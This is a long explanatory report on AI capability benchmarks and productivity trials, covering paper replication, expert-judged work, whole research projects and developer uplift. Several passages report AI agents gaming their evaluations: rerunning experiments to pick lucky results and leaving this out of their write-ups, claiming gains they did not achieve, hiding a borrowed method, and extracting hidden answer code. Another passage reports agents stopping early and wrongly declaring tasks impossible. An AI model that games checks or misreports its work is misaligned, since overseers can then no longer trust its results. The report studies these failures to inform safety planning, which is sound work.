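Most research can't be reduced to one number. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without the original code. The team worked with an author of each paper to write a grading rubric, which took several weeks per paper. Together the 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items, each of which the agent passes or fails.

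Some items cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The testers rerun the agent's code on a clean computer, which helps them spot an agent that just typed in the published numbers.

Every rubric item has a weight. Suppose a paper makes two contributions, and the main one has three times the weight of the other. The agent writes correct code for the main contribution and runs it, but the results don't match the paper's, so it passes two of three equally weighted items. It doesn't attempt the other contribution. Its score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4, or 50%, even though it reproduced none of the paper's results.

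Partial credit reveals small improvements but makes scores easy to misread. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code, and 24.4% on the full version.

Marking one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built an AI judge from OpenAI's o3-mini. For each item, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten most relevant files, then decides whether the agent has passed. The team tested the judge on attempts at five papers that people had already marked. It agreed with the human markers on 83% of items on average, compared with 48% for random guessing, and cost about $66 per paper. Using o1 as the judge raised agreement to 84% and the cost to $830.

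In the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% and o1 scored 13.2%. Many agents stopped early, wrongly declaring the job finished or impossible. When the testers prevented this and told the agents to work in small steps, the ranking reversed, with o1 rising to 24.4% and Claude falling to 16.1%.

For the human baseline, eight people who held or were studying for a machine-learning PhD attempted some of the same papers. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. During a 36-hour run, o1 led at first but barely improved after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. RE-Bench had shown the same pattern. These results date from April 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

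### A blind comparison by experts

For much professional work, nobody can write down in advance everything that makes the result good, so OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts' preferences. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average.

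*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the agent plays an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer. The agent receives a client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards, and produces a quote as an Excel file. An expert in the same occupation then spends more than an hour comparing the agent's file with a professional's, without being told which is which, and ranks them.

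The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of the seven models Patwardhan and colleagues tested, at 47.6%. A professional compared with an equally good colleague would score a little over 50%, because ties count, so AI seemed close to matching the experts.

The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert with strong feelings about AI could have used these clues, perhaps without noticing.

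### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) came out in October 2025, the same month as GDPval, but its results looked very different. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. On average, the projects had taken 29 hours and cost $633. For one project, the client supplied photographs of a set of earbuds and wanted a 3D model and five product animations.

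Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the job they paid for. The agent's work must also fulfil the client's instructions at least as well as the freelancer's. Three people judge each project, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy the rubric and still look amateurish.

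The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly low-paid, so it would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupt files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

### Why the results were so far apart

The type of work explains much more of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5% than the pass mark does, since both tests require an agent to match a professional. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the finished product is usually text or an Office file. RLI projects tend to end in video, audio or 3D models, partly because evaluators have to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. AI models are much better with text than with images and sound. The few RLI projects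 that agents completed in 2025 included written reports and code for interactive charts.

Poor elicitation probably lowered the RLI scores too. In the first round, agents had one hour per project, and their computers lacked a lot of relevant software. Some used a Linux desktop, which can't run Photoshop.

RLI projects also take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but the extra length is a weaker explanation than it seems, since agents don't do worse on the longer RLI projects.

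Both scores have risen quickly since then:

| Benchmark | October 2025 | February 2026 | By July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (wins or ties) | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 |
| RLI (work a client would accept) | 2.5%, Manus | 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The latest RLI figure is on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The data company that runs the leaderboard built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety.

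Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise on the RLI. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project. By July 2026 they had $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised each piece of work until it approved it or the money ran out. Still, Fable 5 scored almost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same tools and scored 8.3%.

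Neither benchmark measures AI research well. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, the part of software that users don't see, because their evaluation website couldn't display it well. Both benchmarks leave out work that involves talking to clients or colleagues. A low RLI score shouldn't reassure safety planners, because an agent that can't animate a pair of earbuds may still be able to speed up a training run.

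### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. GDPval is approaching saturation, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Saturated benchmarks are less useful for safety planning, because a low score on a well-run test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a perfect score shows only that the model is at least good enough to pass.

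Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability. If an agent passes all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as low as 86%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 20. If an agent passes all 200 tasks in a larger test, the equivalent figure is 98.5%.

Developers can make a nearly saturated test more informative by using stricter conditions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results from SRE-Bench, in which an agent must work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts but 88.0% on a single attempt, the more relevant figure for unsupervised work. Developers can also compare the time and money each model needs to reach the same score.

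Another option is to rank models against one another. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, lists ratings instead of win rates against professionals. The ratings come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They use the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so they don't saturate. But Brand and Burnham point out that at least the first version of GDPval-AA compared AI models only with one another, so its ratings couldn't show whether a model was better than a professional.

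Ratings can also fall when a newer model does less work. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol's work should win about 56% of comparisons between the two. Astra took 24 steps per task, while Sol took 45. Astra did better than Sol on most of the firm's other tests, so its rating may be lower here because it did less work per task.

### Why passing doesn't mean the job is automated

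GDPval tasks come with everything the agent needs to know. A real account manager might first have to find out which standards apply, what the client wants and how big a discount the company will accept. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them instructions with less of this context.

Someone also has to check the AI's work for failures. If 84.9% of it is at least as good as the professional's, roughly one piece in seven is still worse, and the files themselves don't show which. When Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time and money AI could save, their main scenario had an expert review every result and redo the task by hand if the AI kept failing. In that scenario the AI is assisting the expert, even though it produces most of the work.

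Brand and Burnham expect saturation to change these jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That would be a large change, but checking can take up much of the time saved. A company that still needs experts to check everything also can't expand its workforce just by running more copies of a model.

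### Newer tests of AI research

Several benchmarks from 2026 test tasks closer to what AI researchers do. OpenAI built an internal set from its own research work, including debugging research systems, running experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on the combined index, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra beat Sol on two of the individual tests, so a higher overall score doesn't mean a model is better at every part of research. OpenAI's table has no human baseline, so readers can't tell whether 57.9% is close to a good researcher's score or far below it.

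KernelBench-Mega tests the narrower skill of writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Faster kernels make training cheaper, so the newsletter Import AI (2026) treats the benchmark as a meaningful signal of how well AI systems can build themselves.

Other designers have tried to restore the messy conditions that earlier benchmarks removed. AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, contains projects that would last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in the working sessions and file collections of real researchers. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends paper replication from machine learning to other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses unsolved scientific problems, so AI systems cannot copy a known answer, but graders also have no known answer to check against.

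### Answers the model has already seen

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or answers were in a model's training data. The model can then score well from memory, which would overstate its ability. The original code for almost every paper in PaperBench is online. Starace and colleagues barred agents from the websites hosting this code and searched the logs for visits to them. They found visits in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs zero. This stops agents from looking up the code during the test, but not from using code the model learned in training.

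Keeping the tasks secret deals with both problems. The RLI team has released only 10 of its 240 projects and uses the other 230 for scoring, but OpenAI has published 220 GDPval tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written tasks to AI developers, wrote more tasks and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on Mercor's extended version. Fable 5 went from 78.6% to 65.3%, which moved it from last to first among the five models listed.

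The change in order suggests that some models had an advantage on the public tasks, either from having seen them or from training on very similar ones. Mercor's tasks may also be harder, but that alone would be more likely to lower all the scores than to put the weakest model on top. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need new tasks.

Another remedy is to use tasks written after a model's training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws before, so it built a version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws could also be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had seen the old ones. The new version still separated the two models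 far better than the original, which was saturated.

GDPval has a milder form of the problem. Brand and Burnham found that in about 5% of its tasks, the agent has to write as if it were an earlier date. One task is to forecast the energy market for the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

### When the grader is wrong

Experts don't always agree on what good work looks like. In GDPval, two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time. OpenAI trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but the company still recommends human grading.

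RLI evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. High agreement was easy to reach because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects without looking at them would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves and the verdicts become less obvious.

Mistakes by a grader can also inflate low scores, because there are more failures to mistake for passes than passes to mistake for failures. Suppose PaperBench's judge wrongly grades 17% of the items an agent deserved to pass and 17% of those it deserved to fail. An agent that deserves 20% would lose 3.4 points and gain 13.6, for a score of about 30%.

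The Center for AI Safety found a larger error when it built an automated judge for the RLI. It adjusted the judge until the combined success rate for four older agents matched the human evaluators' figure of about 3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so the Center considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work AI can do.

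The judge struggled because checking this work requires the same skills as doing it. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which it had made with an image generator. The actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, but a grader had to open it in the right program to see that.

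## Testing AI on whole projects, from the idea to the finished result

A benchmark task comes already chosen and defined. In a whole project, someone also has to decide what to try, notice when an approach has failed and judge when the work is good enough. In 2026, AI agents finished some very large projects in software and mathematics, two of them in 11 days each. But agents did poorly when researchers gave them open-ended questions about AI itself.

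### Large projects that a computer can check

In July 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner described one of the software projects in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, had about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. Anthropic's Claude rewrote it in another language, Rust, in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. A rewrite is unusually easy to check because the new program should behave exactly as the old one did, so any difference points to a mistake.

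In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but mathematicians' proofs leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. Dozens of agents wrote this one in 11 days under a single researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

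In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could avoid exponential growth. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

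In the Bun and Fermat projects, the agents translated a program and a proof that people had already finished, but for 3-SAT, people supplied only a famous question. The 3-SAT result is therefore much better evidence that AI can have ideas of its own. It also rules out the simplest explanation for AI's failures in open-ended research, that AI can only carry out what people have already thought of.

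In all these projects, the agents could check for themselves whether they had succeeded. An agent can try a step, fail and try again thousands of times without taking up an expert's time. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, tests this kind of work by asking agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. METR (2026) wrote in its June progress report that agents could complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. The same agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or predicting what an opponent would do.

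### Rediscovering a training method

Some AI research can also be checked automatically. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, for example, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so well on a low-budget version that METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D, but still thought it unlikely.

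One reason for doubt is that earlier models struggled without a fixed target. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test of the whole research process, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. In this test, an agent must invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human invention that it has never seen. The hidden technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge collection of text.

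Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), which is enough to run eight chips for about two weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up SDPO. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

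Epoch AI then compared each agent's improvement over the existing technique with SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and a lab could have used the extra time to train for longer with the old method, so 35% overstates its benefit. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of training time, and left out gains that the task didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

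Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, according to Owen and Bye, although the model claimed that it had.

SDPO is a successful published method, and most people who try to invent a training technique presumably don't produce one this good. So Sol's 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The test also covers only one discovery in one branch of machine learning.

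### Lucky reruns and misleading write-ups

The excluded gains came partly from luck. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same method end with slightly different scores. When Sol and Fable 5 stopped making progress, both began repeating almost identical runs and keeping the best results. If identical runs typically differ from their average by about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above that average, even if the method has no effect.

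Transcripts of the agents' reasoning show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its final write-up, and only for some results, while Sol didn't mention them at all in its own. Owen and Bye call this likely reward hacking but leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

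Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They explained at length new mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that the agents had drawn on. Most of their statements were accurate, but a reader would still have believed that the agent had invented something useful.

Sol had behaved similarly on simpler work. When METR (2026) ran Sol on software tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same control program. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success.

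Checking misleading write-ups uses up much of the time that agents save researchers. Someone who delegates a project has to decide whether to believe the result, and Owen and Bye had to check every claim themselves. In this test, a careful reader could compare the write-up with the transcripts, but a company with thousands of agents would have far too many transcripts to read.

### When the model already knows the answer

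While Epoch AI was finishing the study, newer models came out that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of having memorised its details. Epoch AI could no longer use these models to test whether AI would come up with the paper's idea independently, but it could still test whether knowing the idea was enough to complete the project.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched for the name in the code it started from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper. None of the models matched the original result.

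Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still limited in carrying out ideas, as well as in having them. Fable 5.1's failure only partly fits that conclusion, because knowing when to persist also takes judgment, even in the part of research that looks like engineering. A method known to work can easily fail the first few times someone tries to build it, and a researcher who trusted the published result would probably have looked for a bug.

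### What acceptance at a workshop shows

InnovationEval still produces a number, but much research doesn't and is usually evaluated by peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and recommend whether to accept it. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system, the AI Scientist, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The system had come up with the ideas, run the experiments and written the papers. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and one paper scored above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana AI then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

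That was a milestone because the system had completed every step of a small research project, but it is only weak evidence of how good the system's research usually is. With one success in three, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Workshops also tend to accept smaller and less finished work than the main conference.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why peer review is a weak test even without these problems. Reviewers often assess papers outside their specialty, and conferences don't expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

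AI-written papers are also cheap to produce. If each paper from a system has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted, and can announce that one without mentioning the other 19. This objection applies less to the AI Scientist, because Sakana AI's three submissions are public knowledge, than to a company that announces only an acceptance.

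A leading conference on language research accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, into its main proceedings in 2025, according to Zochi's developer, Intology. The main proceedings are harder to get into than a workshop. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the referees, so the acceptance doesn't show what the system could have done alone.

### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who asked them

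Kirgis and colleagues tried to replace hurried reviewers with the people best placed to judge the work. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's own authors grade the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. The agent can't look up the results online or recall them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the same problem.

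They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One, which they call Personas, is about how the characters that a language model can adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other, the TabPFN paper, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data such a model was built to handle. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at which approaches were promising.

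The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with a general-purpose control program called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for AI chips, its own computer and full access to the web. They initially had five days, but the researchers added a sixth when both reached the deadline with drafts that their own AI reviewers rated below the required standard. People also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the first versions were almost unreadable.

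The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, wrote that its "experiments and methodological choices were bizarre, and hard to understand". In the TabPFN paper, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no useful signal existed there, a conclusion Viet Nguyen called a "huge leap".

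These graders weren't neutral, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But some of the faults didn't depend on taste. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The Personas paper had no figures in its main text, whereas the human version had 15.

The agents handled the engineering far better than expected. They surveyed the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment, and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing folder, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 of their collaborators before the runs, and 11 answered a question about failures. Nine of those 11 expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen.

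The agents also began with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had started from, but chose poorly among them. The Personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and to compare three methods, but it dropped the other two after five hours, when the first gave some encouraging results. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial datasets that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked, and gave them up within ten hours, which left only their weakest ideas.

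The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but listed the fatal ones alongside dozens of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the paper was accurate but had little substance. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewers, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

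Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents repeatedly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the TabPFN agent caught a statistical error that had briefly made its results look more exciting. The difference may come from the models, since the main runs used Opus 4.8, or from the goal. InnovationEval gave agents a score to raise, and a lucky rerun can raise a score but does much less to improve a paper whose main problem is that its experiments don't answer the question.

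Both human authors did find something interesting in the results. Earlier research had shown that training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training on the style of such answers alone didn't have this effect. A small finding like this can be useful to a researcher who is already reading the agent's work, even when the paper as a whole fails.

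### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

A test that needs the original authors for several days is hard to repeat with every new model. METR added smaller judgment tasks to its measurements in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America describes two of them.

In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI, and METR's researchers score the design. They considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation requires judgment, because a design can look thorough and still measure the wrong thing, and its flaws may not show until someone runs it on several models. It is also part of AI R&D, because developers need evaluations to tell whether a change has improved a model.

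In the other, models grade philosophical arguments, and they did worse at this than people. METR had already used a similar set of material, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Grading such arguments is relevant to AI research because choosing a research direction also means weighing arguments that no quick experiment can settle.

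METR rated evaluation designs from the best models a year ago "clearly below the bar", and rates those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Apparently a design can be just above METR's bar and still not be one that its staff would use. The ratings are also much coarser than a time horizon. Two verbal grades are not enough to predict whether the next step will take three months or three years, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

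Newer models still fall short on ordinary office work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. OpenAI found a similar gap in November, when its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on the tidier tasks in METR's original suite.

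### Poor judgment or too small a budget?

One explanation for the failures is that AI lacks the research judgment to tell which ideas deserve more work, whether an experiment answers the question, or when to start again. Another is that the tests were too small. People had worked for months on the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used, while each agent had six days. The whole study, including pilots, consisted of five runs, while an AI company could run hundreds.

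If budget is what limits agents, they should use up what they have, results should improve as they get more, and a few out of many attempts should be very good. If judgment is what limits them, extra money should make little difference to a single project, because the agent will leave it unspent or spend it on the wrong experiments. Different models should also make similar mistakes, and progress on verifiable tasks should only partly carry over to whole projects.

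The evidence suggests that poor judgment limits agents on a single long project. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model budget and the TabPFN agent about 40%, though both could see how much was left and had been told to use it. The Personas agent devoted its extra day to one new method, which failed. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own control program, Codex, they saw nearly all the same mistakes. Results from METR's RE-Bench had hinted at this in 2024, when extra hours helped human experts much more than they helped agents.

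Some of this could still be a fault in the control programs. A better one might force an agent to finish exploring before it starts writing. Kirgis and colleagues required at least 48 hours of exploration but let a second AI waive the rule if the exploration seemed sufficient, and the agents still moved on early. A stricter rule might have worked better, but a person would then have been deciding when the agent should stop exploring, a decision the agent was bad at making.

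Nobody has properly tested what happens when many agents attempt the same project separately. An agent that leaves half its budget unspent probably wouldn't have done much better with twice as much money, but a hundred agents might include one that starts from a better idea. If each agent has a 5% chance of producing a publishable paper, fifty separate attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one.

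Someone still has to pick out the good papers. On average, those fifty papers would include 2.5 good ones and 47.5 bad ones. An AI reviewer that recognised every good paper but also passed a fifth of the bad ones would approve 12, of which nine or ten would be bad. In mathematics, a proof checker can separate valid proofs from invalid ones almost perfectly, so making many attempts can be worthwhile even if most fail. In open-ended research, extra attempts help only to the extent that someone or something can tell which ones are good. InnovationEval scored runs automatically, but even there, the best of many runs owed part of its score to luck.

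The two explanations therefore overlap, and a lot depends on how well AI can review research. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations reliably rejected bad papers. But as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. A fairly cheap test would be to give AI reviewers a mix of agents' drafts and strong unpublished papers. If they could tell them apart, developers could use their verdicts to choose among attempts and to train models, much as they already use automatic checks in coding and mathematics. AI's research judgment might then improve quickly.

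Safety planners need different precautions for each explanation. If models lack judgment, repeating tests like METR's with each new model would give the most useful warning. If more attempts would be enough, a developer could automate much more research with a model it already has by spending more, and an outside test with a $3,000 budget would give no warning. Testers could guard against this by running the same question at several budgets and publishing how the results change.

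AI agents' poor results on open-ended questions are also less reassuring if AI companies don't need many of those questions answered. Agents have already beaten human experts at several narrower kinds of AI research, such as speeding up the training of small language models. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended and how much is improving a known score.

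## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up skilled workers

Most engineers and researchers still work alongside AI instead of handing it a whole project, and a benchmark can't show how much it helps them. If failures are easy to spot, an agent that fails half its tasks may still save its user a lot of time. Code that passes every automatic test may save her none if she has to rewrite it before colleagues will accept it. A productivity trial measures uplift directly by comparing how long people take with and without AI.

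### A coin toss for each task

Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it would be misleading, because developers tend to choose AI for tasks that suit it. Those may also be the easier tasks, which could go faster even if AI contributed nothing. A randomised trial allows or forbids AI on each task at random. Over many tasks, this spreads easy and hard ones fairly evenly between the two groups, so AI is the likely cause of any large difference in time.

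*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports an early trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which every programmer wrote a basic web server. Those with AI took 56% less time. But this was a textbook exercise, probably similar to a lot of code in the model's training data. Other studies used real work and counted lines of code or changes submitted. Those counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code or developers may split one job into several.

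Developers in METR's 2025 trial listed real tasks that they wanted to do anyway. They described each one before it was randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, so AI couldn't affect what counted as a task.

### Slower, but convinced they were faster

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks in those projects, which took two hours on average. They could use AI on 136 of the tasks, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

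Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

The raw averages showed a bigger slowdown of 34%. By chance, the tasks done with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' advance time estimates, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

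In screen recordings, developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results, which may explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and experienced contributors knew standards that nobody had fully written down for an AI model to use.

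Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still have sped people up a lot on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The tools they studied are also long out of date. The finding about perception may hold up longer, since these skilled developers were wrong about whether AI was helping them even after using it for many hours.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

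| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the raw results are compatible with AI making no difference. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, partly because of what participants said in interviews. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

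METR's main concern is selection bias, a distortion caused by who and what is missing from the data. More developers had started using coding agents, and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept that condition. The people most enthusiastic about AI, who may also gain most from it, were therefore the most likely to decline. Six of the original 16 developers didn't take part, so even the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter wasn't measured on the same group of people.

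Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One held back jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, plus one of those 20-hour jobs. AI cuts the total from 36 hours to 16.4, a saving of 54%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks, the trial records a saving of 10%.

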